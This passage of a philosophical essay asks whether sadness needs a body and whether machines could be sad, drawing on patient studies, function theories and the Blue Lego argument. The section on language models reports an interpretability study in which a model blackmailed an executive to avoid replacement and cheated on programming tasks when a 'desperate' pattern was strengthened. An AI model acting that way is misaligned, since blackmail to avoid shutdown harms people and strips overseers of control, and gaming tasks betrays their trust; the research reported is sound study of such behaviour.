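People with locked-in syndrome are conscious but almost completely paralysed, and many communicate only by blinking or moving their eyes up and down. Unlike the child in her room, they cannot cry aloud or go to their mothers. In *A survey on self-assessed well-being*, Bruno and colleagues (2011) invited 168 members of a French patients' association to rate their well-being on a scale from −5 to +5.

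According to *Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation*, 65 people took part, 72% of them said they were happy, and 7% wished for euthanasia. The 72% figure became a headline, but a writer on the Oxford blog Practical Ethics objected that the survey had gone to the caregivers of 168 patients. Most of those patients are missing from the results, and the most miserable may have been the least likely to reply. By the counts quoted on the blog, 17 people felt as well, or almost as well, as in their happiest times before the illness, another 21 gave lower but still positive ratings, and 18 gave negative ones. The 72% seems to count the remaining nine, whose ratings were in the middle, as happy.

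The happy majority is weak evidence that sadness fades when the body stops moving, because the survey asked about life as a whole, not about episodes of sadness, and plenty of people with working bodies are happy too. The 18 unhappy respondents are more informative, since their answers suggest that someone can be miserable without being able to slump, sob or leave the room. The syndrome is a poor test of bodily feedback, though, because it mainly blocks the brain's commands to the muscles. The heart can still race and the stomach can still tighten, and the brain can still receive signals from them.

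### The man with two hearts

The patient whose body came closest to a mechanical one was C.S., a 32-year-old man with heart failure. Surgeons had connected his heart to an external pump while he waited for a transplant. The pump, which had a polyurethane membrane, lay on his abdomen and moved slightly up and down 80 times a minute. His own heart still beat, out of step with the pump. *The man who feels two hearts* (Couto, Salles and colleagues, 2014) investigated which of the two he would follow when he tried to sense his heartbeat.

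The researchers asked C.S. to tap a key in time with his heart. For each tap, they calculated how far through the interval between two beats it fell, like the position of a hand on a clock face. The synchronisation score is 1 if every tap falls at the same position and 0 if the taps are spread evenly around the clock. C.S. scored 0.64 for the pump and 0.05 for his own heart. When the researchers played his real heartbeat through headphones, he followed that instead, scoring 0.38 for the heart and 0.10 for the pump. After the sound stopped, he went back to following the pump, though less closely than before, scoring 0.13 for the pump and 0.01 for the heart.

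In five healthy men, the brain's electrical response to each natural heartbeat changed when they focused on their bodies, but in C.S. it did not.

C.S. was not clinically depressed, and he recognised emotions in other people normally. He did worse than healthy people at inferring what others were thinking and at responding to pictures of accidental injuries. He also did worse in the same kind of gambling game that patients with autonomic failure had played normally. Couto and colleagues suspected that his altered sense of his heart was responsible. They acknowledged that he was a single case and that he was very anxious at the time, which could have affected his results.

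For the Lego question, the tapping result is more informative than the gambling result, because it shows that a machine made partly of plastic can produce a beat that a person takes for his own heartbeat. But C.S. felt the pump through his skin, much as he would have felt someone tapping on his stomach, and it ran at a constant 80 beats a minute. Terrible news would not have changed its speed, whereas the functional copy's pump would speed up. Nobody tested whether having a pump that did not respond to events made C.S. any less sad.

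### Losing a map of the body

Brain damage can also disrupt bodily feedback by destroying areas that receive it, such as the insula, which some researchers had come to regard as the sole source of human feelings. Damasio, Damasio and Tranel (2013), in *Persistence of Feelings and Sentience after Bilateral Damage of the Insula*, found that a patient still had feelings after encephalitis had destroyed the insula on both sides of his brain. Feinstein, Khalsa and colleagues (2015), in *Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage*, describe someone who remained emotionally aware of pain despite damage to both insulae, the anterior cingulate cortex and the amygdala.

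These cases are evidence that feeling doesn't require the insula, but much weaker evidence that it doesn't require the body, because the brain has other maps of the body. An earlier experiment that Couto and colleagues discuss shows how one route for bodily signals can replace another. A patient with damage to the insula and anterior cingulate on both sides could still detect his heartbeat. Numbing the skin of his chest made him worse at it but made no difference to healthy people, so he had apparently been relying on his skin.

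Terasawa, Kurosaki and colleagues (2015), in *Attenuated sensitivity to the emotions of others by insular lesion*, found that insula damage made people less sensitive to emotions in other people's faces. That is a different ability from feeling sad oneself, so the finding does not settle how much the patients' own sadness had changed.

### Pens, frowns and paralysed faces

Researchers can manipulate the face in healthy volunteers, so this evidence comes from thousands of people instead of a few patients. In the best-known experiment, Fritz Strack and colleagues had people hold a pen either between their teeth, which produces something like a smile, or between their lips, which prevents one. Those who were unknowingly smiling found cartoons funnier.

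In 2016 a team led by Eric-Jan Wagenmakers repeated the experiment in 17 laboratories with 1,894 participants. *Kinds of Replication* reports that the two groups differed by only 0.03 on average, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. But a later meta-analysis, cited in *On the Role of Sensorimotor Experience in Facial Expression Perception*, again supported an effect of facial feedback. In 2022 the Many Smiles Collaboration, which included both supporters and critics of the idea, tested 3,878 people in 19 countries. People who copied a smile from a photograph or deliberately moved the muscles involved reported feeling somewhat happier, while the results for the pen were inconclusive. More recently, *Facial feedback on the perception and memory for emotional faces* reports that the pen made people rate happy faces more positively but did not change their ratings of neutral or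 angry ones.

Nearly all of this work is about smiling. Reisenzein and Stephan mention a smaller number of experiments in which contracting the frown muscles changed people's judgements of sadness. But contracting them also changes judgements of effort, which is not an emotion, so frowning may bring related ideas to mind without making anyone sadder.

Facial paralysis tests whether feedback from the face is necessary for emotion. *Applying Evolutionary Thinking to the Study of Emotion* cites a patient with facial paralysis from Guillain-Barré syndrome who reported normal feelings, and people with Möbius syndrome who experience emotions normally. Möbius syndrome is especially informative because people born with it have never smiled or frowned in the usual way, so they cannot be relying on memories of doing so. Moving one's face therefore seems unnecessary even for learning to have emotions.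 However, the evidence is mostly self-reports from a few people, and the rest of their bodies could still respond.

### Nobody in these studies lacks a body

None of these cases removed every link between body and brain, so they do not show whether sadness would survive without any. Similarly, people can see after losing either eye, but not after losing both. The veterans kept the vagus nerve and the nerves of the face, and hormones in the blood could still reach their brains. People with autonomic failure can still feel their muscles and skin. C.S. had his own heart as well as the pump, and patients with insula damage have other brain areas that map the body. Except in Möbius syndrome, all the losses came after years of ordinary life in a body.

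The evidence best supports the view that the body is a cause of emotion. Its effects are modest, and may be more on how long an emotion lasts than on whether it occurs. One of Hohmann's veterans was still badly frightened when a tyre blew out, but he calmed down as soon as he knew he was safe. Calming down had once taken him two or three hours. *Breathing-driven prefrontal oscillations regulate maintenance of conditioned-fear evoked freezing independently of initiation* reports a similar pattern in mice, whose breathing feedback helped to keep them frozen with fear but did not start the freezing. If sadness works the same way, someone without bodily feedback might take the news of a loss just as hard but recover sooner. None of the studies of patients measured this, although researchers could easily ask people to rate their sadness every few minutes after a sad film.

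Evidence that the body helps cause a feeling does not show that the body is part of the feeling. Beta-blockers, which slow the heart, help some performers with stage fright but usually leave the emotions of healthy people unchanged. Reisenzein and Stephan explain that these performers are partly afraid of their pounding hearts, so the drug removes one source of their fear. They also point out that people may use bodily symptoms to judge how strong their emotions are. A woman who notices that she is crying may conclude that she is sadder than she had thought and rate her sadness higher, though the feeling itself has not changed.

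They also conclude that James's theory is very likely false, mainly because it requires feelings and bodily changes to rise and fall together. A child's fear of a wasp may come and go within seconds as the wasp approaches and retreats, while blood pressure and sweating change more slowly. In studies that follow individuals over time, feelings and physiological changes match only loosely. This is a strong argument against identifying feelings with patterns in the heart, blood vessels and sweat glands. It is a weaker argument against the view that every feeling includes some registration of the body, whether from the signals that remain or from the brain's own predictions, because nobody has studied a person who has neither.

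The results from adults fit well with the idea that a body is needed only for learning, but they could hardly have contradicted it, since all of these adults grew up with bodies. A proper test would need someone who had never received signals from a body, and such a person is unlikely to survive. So we still don't know whether builders would have to copy the brain of someone who had a body to make a calculating machine that could be sad.

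## Can sadness be defined by what it does?

Function theories, which apply functionalism to emotion, define an emotion by what triggers it and what it does for the one who has it. If they are right about sadness, the body matters only for what it contributes to that function, and builders might make a sad machine without copying anyone who had grown up in a body.

### What sadness might be for

The psychologist Richard Lazarus held that an emotion begins with an appraisal of what an event means for a person's well-being. Lazarus (1993), in *From Psychological Stress to the Emotions*, called this meaning a "core relational theme". The theme of sadness is an irrevocable loss. If the child's friend were only on holiday, the child might miss her but could look forward to her return. If someone had driven the friend away out of spite, the child would probably be angry as well. The appraisal can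 be quick and automatic, so the child doesn't have to tell herself that she has suffered a loss. Smith and Lazarus, in *Emotion and Adaptation*, add that the purpose of sadness is to push people to seek help and comfort while they come to terms with what they have lost.

In the theory that the psychologists Keith Oatley and Philip Johnson-Laird published in 1987, an emotion is a signal that spreads through the mind when a plan starts to go better or worse. Anger arises when something blocks a plan, and it leads people to try harder. Sadness arises when a major plan fails or a goal is lost, and it leads people to stop and look for another plan. The signal carries no information about what went wrong, so the theory allows for people feeling low without knowing why. This is harder to explain with Lazarus's theory, because an appraisal of loss has to be about something.

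The psychiatrist Randolph Nesse has argued that low mood evolved because it stops animals from wasting effort on goals they cannot reach. When a child loses a friend and can't repair the loss, giving up and calling for help both make sense, though they may look like opposite responses. Staying in her room saves effort that would not bring her friend back, and crying may bring someone who can comfort her. Which she does may depend on who is at home.

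These descriptions of the function are still very coarse. An automatic trading program that stops buying after heavy losses also withdraws effort from a failing plan, but nobody thinks the program is sad. To exclude it, a theorist has to say more about what happens between the loss and the response. Trying to build that process is one way to find out what the descriptions leave out.

### A robot that loses its companion

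The robot that could reach its charger only when a second robot lowered a ramp is a good place to start. Its builder could borrow a formula from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which machines learn from rewards:

d = r + gV(next) − V(now)

V(now) is the robot's estimate of the charge it will receive in the long run from its present situation, and V(next) is the same estimate for the next situation. The discount factor g, a number below 1, makes later charge count for less, and r is the charge the robot receives at this step. The prediction error, d, is positive when things turn out better than predicted and negative when they turn out worse.

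Suppose that waiting at the foot of the ramp has come to be worth 10, because the companion has always lowered it. Today the companion is gone. The robot receives no charge, so r = 0, and its new situation is worth only 2, since all it can do now is collect a little power from a solar panel. With g = 0.9,

d = 0 + 0.9 × 2 − 10 = −8.2

Another robot, which had always run on its solar panel and valued the foot of the ramp at 2, would register an error of only −0.2 on the same day. This robot is like the child's classmate.

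The error lasts for a single step, but sadness may last all afternoon or much longer. So the builder adds a second quantity, m, a running average of recent errors. At each update, m becomes m + 0.1(d − m). If m was 0 before the loss, it falls to −0.82. The builder also makes the motors run 20% slower for every point that m is below zero, whatever the robot is doing. The neuroscientist Eran Eldar and colleagues have proposed that human mood similarly summarises how far recent events have exceeded or fallen short of expectations.

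Suppose the robot returns to the ramp every day. After each disappointment, it lowers the value of waiting there by half the error, and it updates its mood once per visit.

| Visit | Value of waiting, V(now) | Prediction error, d | Mood afterwards, m | Motor speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −8.2 | −0.82 | 84% |
| 2 | 5.9 | −4.1 | −1.15 | 77% |
| 3 | 3.85 | −2.05 | −1.24 | 75% |
| 4 | 2.83 | −1.03 | −1.22 | 76% |
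| 5 | 2.31 | −0.51 | −1.15 | 77% |

The mood is lowest on the third visit, when the disappointment has shrunk to a quarter of its original size. It then recovers slowly as the robot stops expecting its companion. Many people would recognise this pattern from a real loss, where the worst days can come after the first shock.

The neuroscientists David Anderson and Ralph Adolphs suggested in 2014 that researchers look for certain marks of an emotion state in animals, without deciding what the animals feel. An emotion state is scalable, meaning it comes in degrees. It has a valence, either positive or negative. It persists after its cause has gone. It also generalises, meaning many different events can cause it and it affects many kinds of behaviour. The robot's mood has all four marks. A smaller loss lowers m by less, m is negative, it outlasts the visit to the ramp, and it slows the robot wherever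 it goes.

If a builder can produce all four marks with two lines of arithmetic, the marks are probably too easy for a machine to exhibit. They are better evidence in a mouse, which shares much of its brain structure and evolutionary history with us. They also don't distinguish sadness from fear, which has all four too.

### What the arithmetic leaves out

An error of −8.2 doesn't specify what went wrong. The robot would register the same error if the companion were merely late, or if the ramp had jammed, in which case the sensible response might be to push harder, as an angry person does. To be sad in Lazarus's sense, the robot would have to represent the companion as gone for good. Engineers know roughly how to begin. *Artificial Emotion* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes EMA, a computer model that keeps reassessing its progress towards its goals, the threats to them, and the gap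 between what it expected and what happened. These assessments affect whether it keeps, changes or drops a goal.

Even with this addition, the robot would have lost only a source of charge. If the builder installed a ramp that lowered itself, the value of waiting there would return to 10 and the robot's mood would improve. By contrast, the child would still miss her friend even if another girl took the empty seat. To be sad about its companion, the robot would have to recognise that individual and value it apart from the charge it brings.

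Sadness also disrupts attention. *Towards a Design-Based Analysis of Emotional Episodes* (Wright, Sloman and Beaudoin, 1996) uses grief to illustrate "perturbance", a partial or total loss of control of attention. The child tries to do her homework, but thoughts of her friend keep interrupting, even after she decides not to think about her. The robot can't lose control of its attention because it has no such control. *Architecture-Based Conceptions of Mind* (Sloman, 2002) divides the mind into three layers: one that reacts automatically, one that plans by considering what might happen, and one that monitors and redirects the other two. In some human emotions, the monitoring layer partly loses control of attention. The robot has little more than the reactive layer. A builder could add the other layers and a memory that keeps bringing back the companion, but the controller would be far more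 complicated than a running average.

### Grief with a slow pulse

The robot's mood doesn't require a heartbeat, and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum argues that human grief doesn't depend on any particular bodily state either. Her paper *Emotions as Judgments of Value and Importance* begins with the death of her mother. Nussbaum was in Dublin to give a lecture when she heard that her mother's life was in danger after an operation. She flew to Philadelphia the next day, phoned the hospital when she landed, and learned that her mother had died twenty minutes earlier.

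Nussbaum, adapting the ancient Stoics, argues that grief is a judgement. The thought strikes her that someone of enormous importance in her life is gone for good, and she accepts it. On the plane she could neither accept nor reject that thought, because she didn't know whether her mother would live. She did accept that her mother was in danger, so she felt fear. In the hospital room she accepted the loss, and in her view that acceptance was the grief itself rather than its cause.

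To show that nothing else is essential, she asks whether anyone would take back the word "grief" if some other element were missing. If she had found that her blood pressure was low throughout, or her pulse never went above sixty, she would have had no reason to conclude that she wasn't grieving. She treats fatigue the same way, because hers alternated with periods when she was strangely wide awake.

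This is a good argument against defining grief by one bodily pattern. But it removes the bodily signs one at a time, so, like the studies of patients, it doesn't show that grief could survive without any of them. Nussbaum also writes in a note that emotions, like other mental processes, are bodily, and denies only that bodily movements can account for what an emotion is about. Her definition allows for a grieving machine with no body, but she doesn't argue that there could be one.

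*Emotions are not mere judgments* objects that Nussbaum neglects feeling. She allows that grief may involve feelings with a rich content, such as the feeling that life is empty without someone, but she counts these as judgements. Her view also has difficulty explaining how grief fades. Ten years on, a widower may sincerely judge that the most important person in his life is gone for good, and yet enjoy his lunch. Nussbaum could reply that his wife has become less central to his life than he thinks. That may be true of some widowers, but it is hard to believe of all of them. A simpler explanation is that the judgement has stayed the same but no longer interrupts his work or keeps him at home. If so, the judgement's effects are part of what makes it grief.

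### Anger without heat

In *Can machines have emotions?*, Vaidya (2024) asks whether a "dry" machine, one with no organic parts, could have an emotion. A Lego person would be a dry machine. Vaidya argues from meditation and breathing exercises that anger requires neither a feeling nor a bodily state.

1. If a feeling or a bodily state is essential to anger, nobody can be angry without it.
2. People can use meditation and breathing exercises to get rid of the feeling and the bodily tension while remaining angry.
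3. So neither the feeling nor the bodily state is essential to anger.

After an angry person calms down, the judgement that someone has wronged them remains. Suppose a singer learns just before a concert that her agent has cheated her. She breathes slowly until the heat and tension have gone, gives the concert, and confronts the agent the next morning. According to Vaidya, she still has a reason to confront him because calming herself did not remove the judgement.

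One objection is that calming down replaces one kind of anger with another, each with its own feeling and bodily state. Vaidya replies that this would produce far too many kinds of anger, because every small drop in heart rate would create a new one even when the person noticed no difference. That seems right, but the second step of the argument has another problem, because it needs people who can remove the feeling and the tension completely, not just reduce them. Vaidya thinks that years of training make this possible and accepts that such people would be angry while feeling nothing. A critic can reply that they are no longer angry, though still convinced that someone has wronged them, and the breathing exercises can't show which description is correct.

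Vaidya doesn't apply the argument to every emotion, and holds that rage, sympathy and compassion need a feeling. The argument may not work for sadness. Suppose the child has grown up, her closest friend has died, and she has learned to breathe until the ache in her throat and the heaviness in her limbs are gone. The singer could act on her judgement the next morning, but this woman can do nothing to put right an irrevocable loss. If the tears, the slowness, the returning thoughts and the wish for company all disappear, she seems to be left with only the knowledge that her friend is dead. Nussbaum would not call this grief either. She holds that someone who sincerely says "a person I love deeply is dead, but I am not disturbed at all" is in denial and has not really accepted the loss.

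Sadness also seems possible without the judgement. Vaidya concludes that a person who trembles on a bridge she believes is perfectly safe has a feeling like fear but not fear itself. By the same reasoning, someone who weeps at the end of a film, knowing that nobody has died, is not sad, which most people would find harder to accept.

A more modest version of the argument does apply to sadness. Suppose breathing calms the woman's body and dulls her feeling for an hour. During that hour she still can't concentrate, turns down an invitation, and picks up the phone to call her friend before she remembers. It seems right to call her sad, because the loss is still affecting her attention and plans. So the evidence from emotion regulation supports function theories of sadness better than the view that sadness is a judgement.

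### A pattern for sadness in a language model

Researchers have found that a system with no body can have internal states that do a little of what sadness does. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model from Anthropic that writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. For each of 171 emotions, they had the model write 1,200 short stories about a character experiencing that emotion. They averaged the model's internal activity over the stories for each emotion and subtracted the average over all the emotions. This gave them a pattern of activity for each emotion, which they could look for as the model processed other texts or strengthen artificially.

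The pattern for "sad" appeared when a user wrote that their dog had died that morning after fourteen years together, although the message didn't contain the word. The pattern also made words such as "grief", "tears" and "lonely" more likely to come next. Some of the patterns also affected what the model did. In one test, an earlier version of the model blackmailed an executive 22% of the time to avoid being replaced. Blackmail became considerably more common when the "desperate" pattern was strengthened and rarer when the "calm" pattern was. Sofroniew and colleagues describe their experiments on desperation, calm and affection in the most detail, so there is less evidence about what the "sad" pattern does.

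The patterns have most of Anderson and Adolphs's marks. They come in degrees. For example, the pattern for terror was stronger when a user reported taking 8,000 milligrams of a painkiller than when the dose was 1,000. The patterns differ mainly in how pleasant or unpleasant the emotion is, and this ordering closely matches human ratings of the same emotions. They also generalise across very different texts. But they don't clearly persist. Someone who has just had terrible news stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence, whereas the patterns mostly followed whichever emotion was relevant to the next few words. The researchers looked for a lasting emotional state and found no convincing evidence of one, though they point out that the model can recover the emotion from earlier text when it is needed.

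A more serious difficulty is that the loss isn't the model's own. Much the same pattern appears for a user whose dog has died, for a character in a story, and for Claude's own side of a conversation. A novelist has to understand grief to write well about a widow, but need not have lost a husband. Sofroniew and colleagues reply that the patterns are more than descriptions, because they influence what the model does when it writes as Claude. They call these states "functional emotions" and stress that this does not imply that the model feels anything. Their reply shows that the states have effects, but not that anything matters to the model in the way that Lazarus's appraisals require.

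### A real battery and a sentence about one

Zare (2026), in *Functional Emotion Without Character*, accepts that language models have emotional states of this limited kind and asks what would make such states the machine's own. One requirement is that the machine must regulate some internal condition to keep working. Zare contrasts a depleted battery with a text that describes one. A program can ignore a sentence about its low battery, and a later sentence can contradict it, but the program cannot run on an empty battery, whatever the text says. Zare allows that a text would also count if it actually determined whether the system could keep working.

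Sofroniew and colleagues report that while Claude was writing software, its "desperate" pattern grew stronger as it noted that it had used 501,000 tokens, the units of text that counted against its budget. It is unclear whether the pattern was responding to a real limit or only to words about a limit. To tell these apart, Zare proposes giving a program a budget that actually runs out and checking whether this changes its planning in ways that a description of a shrinking budget does not.

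Zare is right that a real battery constrains a machine in a way that a description of one can't. But a torch also goes out when its battery is empty, so the constraint isn't enough. Zare adds that the machine must monitor the battery's condition and change what it does. Zare's requirement also fits hunger and fear better than sadness. After her friend moves away, the child can eat, sleep and breathe as before. The loss matters because she cares about her friend, even though her survival doesn't depend on the friendship.

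Two of Zare's other conditions come closer to explaining this: a continuing history, in which past events change what the machine now values and expects, and a lasting model of itself. Zare introduces them as conditions for a stable emotional character, not for a single emotion. But a machine could hardly miss a particular friend unless their time together had affected what it now expects and wants.

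### More than sad behaviour

A sceptic could object that this defines only sad behaviour. A toy with a timer could droop and make a sobbing noise every afternoon, and a good actor could do the same far more convincingly. If sadness is defined by what it does, the toy and the actor would both seem to be sad.

A state's effects include its effects on other internal states. If someone disconnects the robot's motors while it is waiting at the ramp, its mood still falls when the companion fails to appear, and it still lowers its expectations, though an observer would see nothing. The toy, by contrast, droops at four o'clock whether or not anyone has gone. Sloman points out more generally that what happens inside a computer program may be far richer than its visible behaviour, because most of its internal processes have no direct connection to the outside. For example, a chess program may evaluate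 thousands of positions before it makes a move.

Sofroniew and colleagues found an example of this in Claude. Strengthening the "desperate" pattern made the model more likely to cheat on programming tasks, yet in one case they describe, its writing showed no clear sign of desperation. Someone who looked only for desperate-sounding text would have missed the state.

So function theories aren't limited to behaviour. The sceptic can still object that they leave out how sadness feels, but that is a different objection, and it applies equally to every functional description, however detailed.

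### Which of the four would count as sad?

The figure isn't sad on any function theory, because nothing inside it registers a loss or changes as a result.

The calculating machine has a stronger claim to sadness under functional definitions than under most bodily theories. It computes what a sad person's brain computes, including the appraisal of a loss, the intrusive thoughts and the decision to give up certain plans. It would be sad by Lazarus's or Nussbaum's definition, provided that something can matter to it. If it copied the brain of a woman who had just lost her brother, it would presumably have her concern for him too. By Zare's standard, though, it would have nothing of its own at stake. It also couldn't cry or go to anyone for comfort, so its sadness would not bring help unless someone connected it to a loudspeaker. Neither seems a good enough reason to deny that it is sad. Locked-in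 patients can be sad without being able to sob or leave the room, and the child's sadness doesn't depend on any threat to her survival.

With the running average added, the self-maintaining body would have a low mood that saves energy after a setback. Vaidya suggests that a self-driving car makes a sort of judgement when it decides whether to brake, and might also accept that the robot judges that something has gone wrong. But this is closer to disappointment about a battery than to sadness about a companion. The robot would have a much better claim to sadness if it recognised its companion, valued it for more than charge and treated it as gone for good, and if the loss disrupted its other activities. Sloman thinks that words like "emotion" refer to loose clusters of abilities with no sharp boundary. If he is right, there may be no definite answer to whether a robot with only some of these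 abilities is sad.

The functional copy is sad on all of these theories. It appraises the loss, gives up the plans that depended on its friend, can't concentrate and looks for comfort, just as the original would. Defining sadness by what it does leaves open whether the copy would also feel sad.

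## If the parts do the same job, does it matter that they are bricks?

Whether the functional copy would feel its sadness depends on whether the right causes and effects are enough for feeling as well as for emotion. Functionalists usually think they are. Hilary Putnam, whose papers of the 1960s gave functionalism its modern form, remarked in "Philosophy and Our Mental Life" that we could be made of Swiss cheese and it wouldn't matter. Putnam knew that cheese can't do what neurons do, but on his view, if a cheese person's parts did affect one another as ours do, that person would have the same psychology as we do.

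### The Martian and the madman

David Lewis, another American philosopher, tested functionalism on two imaginary characters in "Mad Pain and Martian Pain" (1980). The Martian has a hydraulic mind and no neurons. When someone hurts him, cavities in his feet inflate, which makes him groan and try to get away, just as pain makes us do. The madman is a human whose pain is the same brain state as ours but has the wrong causes and effects. Moderate exercise on an empty stomach brings it on, it turns his thoughts to mathematics and makes him snap his fingers, and he doesn't want to be rid of it.

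Lewis wanted a theory on which both the madman and the Martian are in pain. Defining pain by its usual causes and effects excludes the madman, and defining it as a kind of brain activity excludes the Martian. He proposed that a being is in pain if it is in the state that *typically* plays the role of pain in beings of its kind. The madman's brain state plays that role in other people, and the Martian's inflated cavities play it in other Martians.

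The functional copy is like the Martian, with bricks in place of the fluid, so it would be sad on Lewis's theory. Lewis would say it also feels sad, because he thought having a pain and feeling it were the same thing.

A badly built copy is harder to classify. Suppose a builder connects some parts wrongly, so the state that should make the Lego person weep makes it hum and do long division. If there are hundreds of properly built Lego people, this one is sad, just as the madman is in pain. If it is the only Lego person ever built, there is no typical one to compare it with, and the theory seems to imply that it isn't sad. What one Lego person feels would then depend on how many others there are, which is strange.

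### A table for sadness

Putnam's early version of functionalism identified mental states with the states in a machine table. For every combination of state and input, the table lists what the machine will do and which state it will go into next. Here is a table for a machine that checks every morning whether its friend has come.

| Present state | Friend present | Friend absent |
|---|---|---|
| Settled | Plays; stays settled | Calls out; becomes low |
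| Low | Clings to the friend; becomes settled | Keeps still; stays low |

Suppose the machine starts settled, and the friend comes on Monday, stays away on Tuesday and Wednesday, and returns on Thursday. Over the four days, the machine will play, call out, keep still and then cling. It gets the same input on Tuesday and Wednesday but behaves differently, because the friend's absence on Tuesday has changed its state.

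A Lego version needs a lever that rests either on the left (settled) or on the right (low). One rod moves when the friend is present and another when the friend is absent. Each rod first presses one of two keys, depending on where the lever is, and the key starts the gears for the correct action. The rod then pushes the lever to the side that stands for the next state. In an electronic version, a flip-flop, which is a circuit that holds a high or low voltage until something changes it, replaces the lever, and four logic gates replace the four keys. The two machines differ in material and physical structure, but the same table describes both.

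Nobody would call either of them sad. Block (2007), in *What Is Functionalism?*, points out that no functionalist would say a Coke machine desires anything. The functionalist's claim is about a far more complicated table. But even a bigger table would put the whole machine in one state at a time, whereas a person can be sad, hungry and worried about money all at once. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this is why most functionalists now use another method, which Lewis developed from an idea of the mathematician Frank Ramsey and which defines mental states together, by how they interact.

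Block illustrates the method with a deliberately silly theory of pain, and an equally silly theory of sadness will do here. Suppose that losses cause sadness, that sadness causes weeping and brooding, and that brooding causes sleeplessness. Replace the words for mental states with variables, and read ∃ as "there is":

y is sad if and only if ∃x₁ ∃x₂ (losses cause x₁, x₁ causes weeping and x₂, x₂ causes sleeplessness, and y is in x₁)

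The definition isn't circular, because the words "sadness" and "brooding" no longer appear on the right-hand side. It also doesn't specify what x₁ is made of, so a state of some bricks would do. Block thinks such an example makes the weakness of functionalism just as easy to see. It seems conceivable that something could have a state with all these causes and effects and feel nothing. A better theory of sadness would contain many more states and connections between them, but the same worry would arise.

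### How functionalism differs from its neighbours

Behaviourists held that to call someone sad is to say how she is disposed to act. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle compared such dispositions to brittleness. To call a glass brittle is to say that it would break easily, without saying that anything is going on inside it now. Functionalists think something is going on inside a sad person that causes her tears.

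Behaviourists also had trouble describing the dispositions. Someone who wants an ice cream will reach for one only if she recognises it as ice cream and doesn't care more about losing weight, so the description has to mention other mental states. Putnam added perfect actors, who are in pain but never disposed to show it, and perfect pretenders, who groan as if in pain but feel none. A behaviourist has to misdescribe both groups, but a functionalist can say that the actors' pain still has its usual effects on their other mental states and that the pretenders' groans have a different cause.

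People who think only organisms have minds can agree that the functional copy has all the right causes and effects but still deny that it feels anything, because it isn't alive or has the wrong biochemistry. A functionalist will ask what being alive contributes. If it contributes further causes and effects, such as the need to replace worn-out parts, builders could include them in the copy. If it contributes something else, that makes no difference to anything the person does or thinks, so it's unclear why feeling should depend on it.

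### The Blue Lego argument

Joshua Rasmussen, who devised the Blue Lego argument, thinks that bricks are the wrong material however anyone arranges them. On the podcast Chasing Leviathan, he held some Legos and asked whether we could put them together to make a being with private experiences, hopes and images of purple dragons. He calls this the construction problem, and he thinks it remains even for people who believe in God, because God could no more turn a rock into a conscious being than make a square circle.

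The argument has to start from the premise that a Lego brick has no feelings, which few people would dispute. Chad summarises the rest as follows.

1. A brain differs from a Lego brick only in material respects that an outside observer could describe, such as shape, position, motion and functions of these. None of them adds up to a first-person conscious feeling.
2. So a brain, considered only physically, has no feelings.
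3. But I have feelings.
4. So I am not merely a physical brain.

A tower of bricks can be two metres tall even though no single brick is, so the fact that no brick has feelings doesn't by itself show that nothing built from bricks does. For other properties, this kind of inference works. If none of the bricks is blue, a wall made only of them won't be blue either. So we need to know whether feeling is more like height or more like colour, and Rasmussen's premise about brains and bricks is supposed to settle this.

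Rasmussen also uses Lego in a paper against non-reductive physicalism, the view that mental properties depend on physical properties without being identical to them. He argues that if a stack of *n* blocks is physical, so is a stack of *n* + 1. A blog post, *On Rasmussen's "Against non-reductive physicalism"*, objects that a tower of 10<sup>90</sup> pieces could not be physical, because the universe doesn't contain enough particles to build it. But such a tower would be physical if it did exist. A functionalist can accept Rasmussen's principle that adding bricks never makes a stack non-physical, and can still hold that some physical things have feelings.

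The controversial premise of the Blue Lego argument is that shape, position, motion and functions of these never add up to a feeling. "Functions of these" seems to cover anything one could work out from the shapes and motions, including which machine table the bricks realize. Functionalists believe a feeling is that sort of thing, so they will reject the premise unless Rasmussen can support it independently.

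He argues from introspection. In a passage that Weinberger quotes in a review of Rasmussen's book *Who Are You, Really?*, he asks readers to attend to a sensation and then to some swirling sand. He thinks they will see at once that the shape the sand makes isn't a sensation. In his view, adding more sand wouldn't help, because sand is the wrong kind of thing, just as no number could be complex enough to be a bowling ball.

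The comparison is vivid, but it compares an ache, which we feel, with a brain process, which we observe from outside. A vibrating phone feels like a tremor in a pocket and looks like a blur on a table. The tremor doesn't resemble the blur, yet both are perceptions of the same kind of motion. Likewise, an ache might be a brain process even if the process looks nothing like an ache.

Rasmussen's own account of introspection makes the difficulty worse. *Who Are You, Really?* (Rasmussen, 2023) argues that we are directly acquainted with our experiences, and that introspective mistakes come from inferences that go beyond this acquaintance. For example, someone may be right about how a grey cube looks to her but wrong about what shade of grey it is. By this standard, a sad woman can be certain that she has an ache in her throat. But if she concludes that the ache isn't a pattern of moving parts,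 she seems to be making an inference of this kind, because introspection doesn't show her what the ache consists of.

On the podcast he offered another example, in which someone dreams of a mountain that explodes into particles. Could those particles form a conscious being that hopes the dreamer won't wake up? It seems obvious that they couldn't, but a functionalist can explain why. The dreamer's brain produces the whole scene, and the particles have no more effect on one another than the painted eyes and mouth of the Lego figure do. Under the heading "Not Lego", an essay on the site Resilience calls the idea that matter is inert a common misimpression. Loose bricks in someone's hand do seem inert, which may be why the argument is appealing.

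Rasmussen also makes the weaker claim that no description of moving particles lets us *see* that they would have feelings. This is much harder to deny. He takes it as a reason to treat consciousness as fundamental and explain matter in terms of it. That is one response, but the claim is only about what we can explain, so it doesn't show that a Lego copy would feel nothing.

### Could billiard balls be angry?

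In *Angry Atoms*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence, says we can easily imagine a hand made of tiny billiard balls, because hands and billiard balls both push things, but find it much harder to imagine how billiard balls could be angry. "Tiny frowny faces on the billiard balls?" he asks. A hunter-gatherer who had never heard of neurons or computers would see no way to get from balls that only push to a man who plants scorpions in his enemy's tent at night.

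According to Yudkowsky, the hunter-gatherer lacks the idea of computation. A chess program works through its possible moves, the opponent's replies and its own replies to those. It scores the furthest positions it reaches, then works backwards to find the best next move. Each step is mechanical, and the computer's transistors don't need chess pieces carved on them. A planner built in the same way could choose actions by scoring their predicted outcomes. Alcohol could make it behave more angrily by changing the part that does the scoring.

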